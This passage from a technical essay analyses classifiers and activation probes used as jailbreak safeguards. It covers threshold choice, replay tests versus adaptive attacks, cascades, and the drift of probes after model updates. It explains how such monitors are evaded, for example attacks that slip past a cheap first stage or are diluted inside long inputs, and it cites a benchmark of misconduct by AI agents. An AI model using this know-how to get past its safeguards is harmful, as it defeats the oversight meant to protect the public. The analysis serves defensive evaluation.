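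Setting the threshold better cannot remove this problem either. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs carefully, yet they say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### How developers choose a threshold

For the prototype's successor, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They ruled out any combination that exceeded any of three limits on false positives, then kept the one that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak set. The system could block at most 5% of single-turn requests from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Compared with the model without classifiers, it could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's multi-turn requests and by at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that are hard to recognise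 as harmless.

So Anthropic first fixed the acceptable level of refusals, then got as much detection as it could within that limit. That is a sensible way to build a product, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of robustness. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) states formally that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the miss rate. If two classifiers both refused 1.74% of harmless traffic, one with a gap of 3 between its means would miss 19% of attacks, while one with a gap of 1 would miss 87%.

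The same paper bounds how far the true false-positive rate can exceed its target when a developer sets the threshold from a sample of m harmless requests. With 95% confidence, the excess is at most √(ln 40 / (2m)). For 5,000 requests this is 1.9 percentage points, too large to help a developer aiming for 0.1%. Reducing the bound to 0.05 points would take more than seven million requests. The bound is cautious, but small samples are still a problem at low refusal rates. Anthropic's figure of 0.38 extra percentage points came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 of them.

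Other rules lead to very different thresholds. Google DeepMind weights a false positive ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Leaving aside its smaller weight for harmless security questions, this rule would put the threshold in the worked example at 2.27, where the classifier refuses 1.2% of harmless requests and misses 23% of attacks. Kramár and colleagues also chose thresholds on different kinds of data from those they used for the final test, so that the test would not make the chosen thresholds look better than they were.

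*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two further rules. One gives equal weight to the two error rates, which in the worked example puts the threshold at 1.5 and makes both rates 6.7%. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known attack, so that the classifier misses none of them. That threshold depends on how many attacks the developer has collected, because a larger collection will usually have a lower minimum score. With 100 attacks, the classifier in the example would typically refuse about 31% of harmless traffic, and with 1,000 it would refuse about 60%. A developer who insists on catching every known attack is therefore likely to end up with a classifier like Anthropic's prototype, and a new attack may still get through.

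A middle course is to set a strict limit on false positives and reject the classifier if detection at that limit is too poor. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends this after tests on sorting emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, cutting false positives from 4.0% to 0.8% lowered detection by 6.3 percentage points, which may be acceptable. With GPT-4o, the loss was unacceptable until the researchers averaged three runs, and even then detection was only 73%. The paper also advises developers to set the threshold again after any change to the model or its prompt.

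### Whose harmless requests?

All of these rules need a sample of harmless traffic, and a poorly chosen sample can make a classifier far stricter than its developer intended. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on a curated collection of instructions so that detectors would wrongly flag 5% of them. When they applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users, one detector flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the protected model. On Llama 2, where it flagged 24%, it also caught 96.5% of attacks on average. A reader who saw only the detection figure would not have known that the prototype was over-restrictive. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts controlled false positives better, but the detectors then showed serious gaps for some types of attack.

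A system can also refuse less in production than it was set to. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and in production these refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The lower rates are good for users, but two classifiers with the same nominal setting can differ by nearly a factor of two in how much they refuse.

Subject matter makes a bigger difference. Sharma and colleagues tested the successor to Anthropic's prototype on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38-point increase in refusals on general traffic. The safeguard also blocked 26% of the graduate-level exam questions, so a research chemist might find it close to unusable even though ordinary users would hardly notice it.

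The worked example shows why raising the threshold doesn't solve the chemist's problem. A threshold of 2.67 refuses 0.38% of general traffic. If a quarter of expert chemistry questions score above it, their mean score must be about 2, only one unit below the mean for attacks. To cut refusals of those questions to 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 3.7, which would increase the share of attacks missed from 37% to 75%.

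The chemist needs a classifier that better distinguishes the two kinds of question. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by retraining with more examples of the harmless subjects that an earlier version had tended to block.

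## Retraining the classifier and replaying old attacks

Retraining can help the research chemist in a way that raising the threshold can't, because it changes the scores. A harmless question about solvents might drop from 2.8 to 0.5 while a request for a nerve agent stays at 3. With a single classifier, a strict threshold catches every attack that a looser one catches. Retraining removes this guarantee because the old and new classifiers can miss different attacks, so the new version could be more robust or less.

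The miss rate does not show whether retraining has changed which attacks get through. In the worked example, the strict classifier missed about 22 attacks in 10,000. Suppose engineers retrain it until it refuses only 1.74% of harmless traffic and again misses 22 in 10,000. These may be the same 22 attacks, or 22 that the old classifier blocked. If the old classifier blocked them, anyone who had saved those failed attempts would now have 22 attacks that work.

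### Two retrained systems

Sharma and colleagues describe two successors to the prototype, one with the same broad scope and one for chemical weapons only, which Anthropic tested in different ways. The paper's comparison with the prototype used the broad system, while the 0.38-point figure comes from the chemical-weapons system. Anthropic's summary for general readers attributes both "similar robustness" and the 0.38-point figure to a single "updated version".

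| | Prototype | Broad successor | Chemical-weapons successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden subjects | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same | Chemical weapons only |
| Training data from automated red teaming | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protected model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
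| Refusals | 44% of traffic | 1.74% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Test | 183 people over two months | A tenth of those people's prompts, replayed | 10,000 synthetic attacks |

The written rules, the thresholds and the amount of training data also changed. Some of these changes probably made the classifiers better at telling attacks from harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues trained chemical-weapons classifiers with and without examples written from a list of harmless subjects, and found that the examples improved robustness by more than 40%. A classifier trained on plenty of ordinary chemistry gives it lower scores, so engineers can lower the threshold to catch more attacks without refusing more ordinary chemistry requests.

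The chemical-weapons classifiers started from a version of Haiku trained only to predict text. Versions also trained to be helpful and harmless did worse, probably because that training had already taught them a different standard of harm. Such a model may, for example, treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the rules forbid only chemical weapons. More training data also helped, as did more variations on each example, such as translations and paraphrases.

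So a successor could quite plausibly refuse far less than the prototype and resist attacks equally well. We need the test results to tell whether these two did.

### Replaying the testers' prompts

Anthropic ran a replay test on the broad successor, which means running attacks collected against an old system on a new one, unchanged. The attacks were the same random tenth of the bounty prompts on which the prototype had an attack success rate of 0.5%. The successor's rate was lower. In an appendix to the paper, Anthropic more cautiously describes the new classifiers as having "the same level of robustness", which seems the better reading when both rates are so close to zero.

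This result limits how many old attacks the retraining could have revived. If fewer than 0.5% of the prompts succeeded on the successor, then fewer than 0.5% can have failed on the prototype and succeeded on the successor. But only 16% of the prompts obtained harmful content even from a model with no safety training, so the limit is about 3% of the prompts that could work at all.

The comparison also favours the successor because the testers wrote their prompts against the prototype. For example, two equally good classifiers might each let through 2% of new attack ideas but make unrelated mistakes. A tester attacking the first one needs about 50 ideas to find one that works, and then reuses it on nine more questions. Ten of the 59 prompts in the log therefore get past the first classifier, a success rate of 17%. The same prompts succeed about 2% of the time when replayed on the second classifier.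 The second classifier looks eight times as robust, though a tester who attacked it from scratch would also need about 50 ideas.

Real classifiers built by the same team share many of their mistakes, so the bias is smaller in practice than in this example. But sampling the log at random does not remove the bias, which would make a successor of equal quality look better than the prototype.

Under the bounty's lenient grading, some long but unhelpful answers counted as successful attacks. Blocking some of these answers would lower the successor's attack success rate without withholding any dangerous information.

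### Ten thousand synthetic attacks

To test the chemical-weapons successor, Anthropic generated a new set of attacks on ten questions. Software combined published jailbreak techniques, techniques staff had found while attacking prototypes, and changes to the text such as translation. The researchers then removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model with no safety training, so this set contained far fewer ineffective prompts than the bounty log. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, and the rise in refusals was small enough to be due to chance.

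This is good evidence that the classifiers blocked most attacks of these kinds, but the paper doesn't report how the prototype did on the same set. The prototype's 0.5% and the successor's 4.4% come from different prompts about different subjects, so they don't show that the successor was nine times as likely to let an attack through. The results are closer when each rate is divided by the same prompts' success rate without classifiers. By that measure, the prototype's classifiers stopped about 96% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the successor's stopped about 95%. But the prompts used on the prototype were written by people who could see what it blocked and were trying to get past it, while those used on the successor were assembled by software that recombined techniques.

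The researchers tried to test whether the classifiers could handle unfamiliar attacks. They set aside 5,681 attempts whose techniques and text changes did not appear among the variations in the training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks. The output classifiers did better on these attempts than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. Although the requests were unfamiliar, the answers they produced may have resembled those in training. Many of the attempts also seemed to degrade the protected model's answers, which made the answers look suspicious. A human attacker would notice the poor answers and try something else, so the classifiers' success here may be weak evidence of how well they would handle attacks that a person would keep using.

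Anthropic had also tuned the thresholds on its jailbreak set, which inflates the result. This effect should be slight, because there were only two thresholds and thousands of attacks. Repeated use of the same attacks during development would matter more. Sharma and colleagues advise other developers to combine jailbreaks into an evaluation set for "hill climbing", which means repeatedly adjusting a system to improve its score. After many rounds, a high score partly reflects how well the system fits that particular set.

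Of the 10,000 attacks, 440 (4.4%) still worked. No single text transformation got answers to all ten questions, which is some evidence against an easy universal jailbreak. But a person could improve on any of the 440, and replaying a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how far they would get.

### The transfer argument

Anthropic wrote that it had improved the system "to achieve a similar level of robustness" with fewer refusals and lower costs. It did not present its reasoning as a formal argument, but the inference needs something like these steps:

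1. Skilled people attacked the prototype for two months, and it held.
2. The successor uses the same method.
3. The successor does at least as well as the prototype on fixed attacks.
4. Results on fixed attacks predict results against adaptive attackers, who study the system in front of them and change their approach.
5. Therefore, the successor is about as robust as the prototype.

The first premise is true only in the sense that no report answered all ten questions. The bounty had too few testers to rule out that one or two in a hundred could succeed.

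The second is also true, but it supports less than it seems to. The bounty showed that Anthropic's method can produce a classifier that withstands this much effort, not that it always will. In their own experiments, Sharma and colleagues found large differences in robustness between constitutional classifiers that differed only in their size, the amount of training data or the list of harmless subjects.

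The replay supports the third premise for the broad successor, though it was somewhat biased in that successor's favour. For the chemical-weapons successor, the premise rests on a guess that a method that worked on four kinds of weapon also works on one. The guess is reasonable because the task is narrower, but the chemical-weapons system had different training data and guarded a newer model.

### Why fixed attacks predict so little

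The fourth premise is the weakest. Sharma and colleagues warn that the results of their replay may not be fully representative because the testers "did not specifically target this system".

A fixed test estimates how often a classifier fails on a given collection of inputs, but an adaptive attacker looks for any input on which it fails and then uses that input repeatedly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly.

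Carlini and colleagues were writing after years in which researchers had proposed defences for image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool, and others had quickly broken most of them. The paper calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Even developers who tried adaptive attacks often did them badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests.

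Changing a defence after the test creates a further problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the developer then modifies the defence, an attack is adaptive only if it takes account of the new version. By this definition, the bounty was an adaptive test of the prototype but not of either successor.

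Researchers have since found the same pattern in safeguards for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports attacks on twelve published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

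Four of the twelve defences were separate classifiers that screen text, making them the closest to Anthropic's safeguard. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The group also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Where the group compared methods directly, the participants collectively beat every defence, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the fixed attacks never succeeded.

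These rates should not be applied to Anthropic's classifiers. Most of the four screening classifiers were built on a much smaller and older kind of language model, and the automated attacker received their confidence scores, which the bounty's testers did not. The attacks also had no tight limit on computing power, because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. Many of the attacks needed only one bad result, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on nearly all of a set of questions. Still, the original figures were badly misleading about most of these defences.

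The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

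The prompt-injection results also count against a weaker claim, which doesn't predict the exact rate but says that the system with the better score on fixed attacks will also be better against adaptive ones. That claim would be enough for the transfer argument, since the successor did at least as well as the prototype on fixed attacks. But adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that looked strongest on fixed attacks, which is worse than the average for all the defences. Nasr and colleagues also observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

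Attacks on Anthropic's own systems provide further evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that people who later attacked a retrained system with the same two-classifier design found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities.

### Updates that break old cases

After the classifier is retrained, an attacker might succeed just by repeating attacks that failed before. Researchers who study software updates call this kind of problem a regression, meaning that something that used to work no longer does.

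Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured it in classifiers that detect malicious phone apps. These classifiers need frequent updates because new malware appears constantly. Let N be the share of cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and P the share that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right. The change in the overall error rate is then

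N − P.

Errors fall by two percentage points whether N is 1% and P is 3% or N is 10% and P is 12%, but far more old threats come back in the second case. Ghiani and colleagues found that up to 3–6% of previously detected malware could escape detection after an update, even when average performance improved. Replaying the bounty prompts limits the corresponding loss to about 3% of the workable attacks, so a regression at the lower end of that range is still possible.

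The same thing happens to robustness. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack. For each pair, they counted the test images on which they could fool the newer classifier, which was more robust on average, but not the older one. They attacked each classifier afresh instead of replaying old attacks. Between roughly 2% and 6% of the images fell into this group.

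In one such update, the share of images on which an attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 robust images out of 2,000 tested. But the new classifier had become vulnerable on 126 images where the old one had been robust, and had become robust on 144 others. A developer who published only the two percentages would leave out the fact that the result had changed on 270 images.

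Angioni and colleagues also showed that further training can make a classifier more accurate on ordinary inputs but much less robust to attacks. They tried an existing technique designed to preserve accuracy on ordinary images by penalising a new classifier for errors the old one didn't make. In one case it reduced errors on ordinary images from 12.9% to 5.4%, but errors on attacked images rose from 40.7% to 84.1%. Retraining a safeguard mainly to reduce false positives could also make it less robust, though image classifiers differ enough from Anthropic's that the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over.

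Developers cannot easily tell in advance which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six language model updates on six benchmarks and found no single warning sign that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence in its answers was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new versions worked better on harder mathematics and code. A developer who wants to know which stored attacks have started working again therefore has to rerun them.

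Newer models as a whole aren't reliably safer either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large for sampling error to explain. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) searched automatically for attacks on Google's Gemma models. The attack success rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Mitra did three runs per model and treats the pattern as suggestive. Neither study isolates the effect of changing a classifier, but both are reasons not to assume that a later version is as resistant as the one before it.

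Sharma and colleagues advise developers to build regression tests, because a new system can become especially vulnerable to one type of jailbreak while looking better overall.

### What replay is good for

A reasonable defense of Anthropic's replay is that most people will use known attacks. Anthropic had non-expert attackers in mind, who are more likely to copy a jailbreak from the internet than to invent one. Ghiani and colleagues make a similar point about malware, where a fairly small number of Android families dominate for years and criminals reuse old samples or modify them slightly. A safeguard that blocks every jailbreak in circulation makes attacks harder for non-experts, even if an expert could still break it.

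Replay also makes comparison easier because both versions face the same attacks, whereas in a live test a new version may do better because the testers were tired, less skilled or had less time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that publishes AI tests, extends this kind of comparison to many systems. It sends each system a set of hazardous prompts, first plainly and then altered with known jailbreak techniques, and grades both sets by the same criteria. The "resilience gap" is the fall in the rate of acceptable answers. If a system answers acceptably 95% of the time on the plain prompts and 80% on the altered ones, its gap is 15 percentage points. The gap separates weakness against jailbreaks from a general tendency to give harmful answers, while a single attack success rate combines the two.

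A bad result in a replay is also more informative than a good one. If the broad successor had let through 5% of the bounty prompts, Anthropic would have known, without running another two-month bounty, that the successor was weaker than the prototype against those testers. The good result Anthropic got was a reason to go on to human testing of the new version.

A good result on replayed attacks is informative only if the developer kept those attacks out of the training data. Holding out individual prompts only partly solves this, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other, and a classifier trained on half of them has an advantage on the rest. In later work, Cunningham and colleagues built a replay set of about 7,000 exchanges, all from people whose exchanges had never been used to train any classifier. Leaving out whole people gives a fairer test of how a classifier handles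 someone new, though everyone in the set was still attacking an earlier system.

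## Cheaper designs and a new protected model

Retraining can make a large classifier more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to run it. Anthropic's prototype checked traffic with two classifiers as big as the model they guarded. Engineers can reduce the compute by using smaller classifiers, running the larger ones on less of the traffic, or reusing calculations the protected model has already made. By January 2026 Anthropic had done all three and also changed the protected model several times.

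### Smaller classifiers

To measure the effect of size, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of data, and compared the share of attacks each caught at a fixed false-positive rate. Robustness rose consistently with size. The gap in robustness between familiar and unfamiliar attacks was also narrower for the larger input classifiers. A developer who shrinks a classifier should therefore expect to lose more robustness to unfamiliar attacks than to familiar ones, and a replay test would understate the loss because it uses only familiar attacks.

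This holds when nothing else changes, but other things usually change too. More and better training data can help make up for a smaller size, as in Anthropic's move from Sonnet to Haiku. The experiment also compared models from a single series, so it doesn't show whether a small model from 2025 makes a better or worse classifier than a large one from 2024.

### Screening everything cheaply

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. If the first stage costs C₁ per exchange, the second costs C₂, and the first stage passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost is

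C₁ + f × C₂.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second stage on all traffic (0.33 + 0.10), and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier it replaced, but a newer second-stage classifier and the software improvements that came with it gave a threefold reduction by themselves, so the cascade accounted for the smaller part of the saving.

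The first stage can flag a lot of harmless traffic because a flag leads only to a second check. Its misses matter much more. The system blocks an attack only if both stages catch it, so the share it blocks is

p₁ × p₂,

where p₁ is the share of attacks the first stage catches and p₂ is the share of those that the second stage also catches. If p₁ is 98% and p₂ is 99%, the cascade blocks about 97%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 98%. The calculation treats the stages' errors as independent, but that assumption hardly matters here. If the stages miss 2% and 1% of all attacks, the total missed must be between 2% and 3%, depending on how far the misses overlap.

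Putting a first stage that uses little compute in front of an unchanged classifier has the same logical effect as raising the classifier's threshold. The cascade blocks a subset of what the classifier blocked alone, so every attack that got past the classifier also gets past the cascade, and some new ones may too. Refusals also fall, and engineers can then lower the second stage's threshold to recover some detection. This can work well on a fixed set of attacks. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), another Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than its stronger classifier alone at the same false-positive rates. This is probably because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first removed many of the second's false positives but few of its correct detections.

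According to the same study, the gain may not survive an adaptive attacker. An attack that reliably gets past the first stage undetected never reaches the second, however good the second is. The 2% that the first stage misses in the example matters little if attacks arrive at random, but an attacker who finds one method in that 2% can keep using it.

A developer must also estimate p₁ from a set of attacks. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the "vast majority" of attacks from internal red teaming. Those attacks were aimed at other systems, so this estimate of the ceiling comes from a replay test. Even if a red team had tried and failed for two months to beat the second-stage classifier alone, that result would not set a minimum for the cascade's robustness.

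Google DeepMind uses a different rule. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a cheap first stage clears requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends only the middle range to a language model. The first stage can therefore block an attack that the language model would have missed, though low-scoring attacks still pass without reaching the second stage. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either stage alone, and a cascade that cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request still had a lower error than Flash. The margins of error were wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

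### Probes

The first stage in that cascade was a probe. As a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of numbers, its activations, at each of its layers. They encode what the model has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training finds the weights that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

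The protected model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

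Probes perform well for the amount of computation they use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared them with separate classifiers that needed between 0.6% and 25% of the protected model's computation. The better probes' performance fell between that of the classifiers at 2% and 9%. In the 2026 paper, a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks in the replay set of 7,000 exchanges, nearly matching a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

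Results on other tasks are weaker. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of such conversations and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither should work alone where a false positive directly affects a user, but that a probe allowed to flag 20–40% of harmless traffic could be a useful first filter. The same ceiling applies here, since a cascade can't catch more than 43% if its first stage catches only 43%, so the first stage has to flag more traffic.

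### Why two classifiers can beat one

A developer can also average the scores of a probe and a separate classifier. In the worked example from the discussion of thresholds, harmless and harmful scores had means 3 standard deviations apart. Suppose two classifiers are equally good by that measure, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (rho). Averaging leaves the distance between the means unchanged but shrinks the random variation, so the gap becomes

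3 × √(2 / (1 + ρ)) standard deviations.

| Correlation between errors | Gap between the means | Attacks missed when 0.05% of harmless traffic is refused |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier only | 3.0 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 43% |
| 0 | 4.2 | 17% |

Combining two classifiers helps much more when their mistakes are unrelated than when they make nearly the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on attacks were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's gave the lowest attack success rate of the combinations they tried. They chose the best weights using the same attacks they used for the final measurement, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

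All of this evidence comes from replayed attacks, and the correlation could be higher for attacks aimed at the combined system. Anthropic's publications disagree somewhat about how well probes will hold up. Its 2026 summary for general readers describes them as harder to fool, because manipulating a model's internal representations is harder than manipulating its answers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are integrated into the model being attacked. I/O tests on old attacks can't resolve the disagreement, because the people who wrote those attacks had no probe to defeat.

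### The 2026 production system

Anthropic's production design puts these pieces together. A probe watches every exchange as Claude writes its answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the answer together. The final score is

0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier,

with both scores expressed as logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). If the probe puts the chance of harm at 60% and the classifier puts it at 99%, the logits are 0.41 and 4.60, and the weighted result is 2.29, or 91%.

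Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. So the second stage cleared more than 99% of escalated exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with the cost of the two-classifier design set at 100:

| System | What checks the traffic | Protected model | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
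|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | Haiku 3.5 on requests, a smaller model on answers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | Haiku 3.5 on requests and answers together | Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | A small internal model, then Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | A probe, then the probe and Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier, though it refuses slightly more traffic. Red teamers found the fewest serious vulnerabilities per query in it. But each system in the table differs from the one before it in more than one respect. For example, the cascade that replaced the single classifier also used a newer generation of Haiku.

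Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% extra computation applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4, but the system guarded Sonnet 4.5. The overhead is a percentage of the protected model's computation, so the same second-stage classifier adds a smaller percentage when the protected model uses more.

Anthropic still trains on synthetic examples written from a constitution, but this design's classifiers, thresholds, architecture and protected model all differ from the 2024 prototype's, so Anthropic needed new tests of its robustness.

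### Long inputs and tools

A cheaper design can also fail on kinds of traffic the original test didn't include. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short texts, then tested them on very long ones, including some with harmful requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99.13% of these attacks, because a harmful request that takes up 100 tokens out of 900,000 contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average.

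Using the highest score instead of the average causes false alarms, because a longer text gives harmless words more chances to score high by accident. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long texts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long texts. Training a probe on long texts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

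The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 9% of short ones. Cheaper language models also had trouble with long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of them and the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55%, although their miss rates were much closer on short attacks.

Anthropic's published comparisons don't cover this range. Sharma and colleagues excluded examples of more than 100,000 tokens when they measured the effect of classifier size, and Cunningham and colleagues limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with classifiers. The average exchange in the earlier sample of Claude traffic was already about 20,000 tokens long.

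There is even less evidence about agents, models that take actions with software tools over many steps. McKenzie and colleagues tested on some synthetic examples of tool use, but they were looking for high-stakes situations, not jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their bounty tested a chatbot with preset questions and left robustness in other settings open. An agent's input may include web pages, files and the output of programs, so most of it could differ from the chats on which a classifier has performed well.

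### When the protected model changes

A separate classifier takes ordinary text as input, so a developer can use it with a new protected model without altering it. Its error rates may still change. For instance, a newer model may write longer answers, which gives a classifier that stops an answer at the first score above a threshold more chances to stop a harmless one.

Moving a probe to a new model is harder because its weights are fitted to one model's activations, and those activations have no fixed meaning from one model to the next. If the new model has a different number of activations per layer, the old probe won't run. If the number is the same, the probe will run, but its scores may be wrong.

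Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two small open models. Duan trained probes for four tasks, froze them, changed the models, and measured the AUROC again. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely caused a large drop in AUROC (0.05 or more) in only 1–3% of cases and made no probe unusable, which Duan defined as an AUROC below 0.70. Fine-tuning (further training) caused large drops in 43–54% of cases and made the probe unusable in about 14%. Across all the updates, 36% of probes for harmful requests had a large drop.

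The information the probes relied on was usually still in the updated model, and retraining a probe on that model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also mapped the new activations back onto the old ones, which needs no labelled examples, and this repaired all 111 damaged cases. However, the standard for a repair was fairly low. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the AUROC it had lost or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

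As described earlier, AUROC has the weakness of being the same at every threshold. Suppose a model update in the worked example lowers every score by one unit while the threshold stays at 2.11. Refusals of harmless traffic fall from 1.74% to 0.09%, but missed attacks rise from 19% to 54%. The AUROC doesn't change, because every attack still ranks where it did.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts like this in real models. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. They repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version,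 the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by less than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would not have triggered an alarm in any of the 18 comparisons.

In the ten cases where false positives doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so the safeguard would have become stricter and users would have complained. The remaining case is the dangerous one, because detection fell from 74% to 37% between two versions of the instruction-following Mistral model. False positives also fell, to about one-eighteenth of their former rate, so a developer who watched only for complaints about refusals would have thought the update had gone well.

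Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within a few per cent of its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reported this repair. The detection rate then depended on the updated model. After the first Mistral update, it fell from 40% to 35% on one set of prompts and from 71% to 63% on another. Mapping the activations back, Duan's preferred repair, kept the AUROC high but often left the false-positive rate far from its target.

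These experiments used simple probes on models of at most about 9 billion parameters, and most of the test prompts were not jailbreaks. Compression may also be less safe than Duan's results suggest. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which a probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after pruning, a form of compression that removes some of a model's weights.

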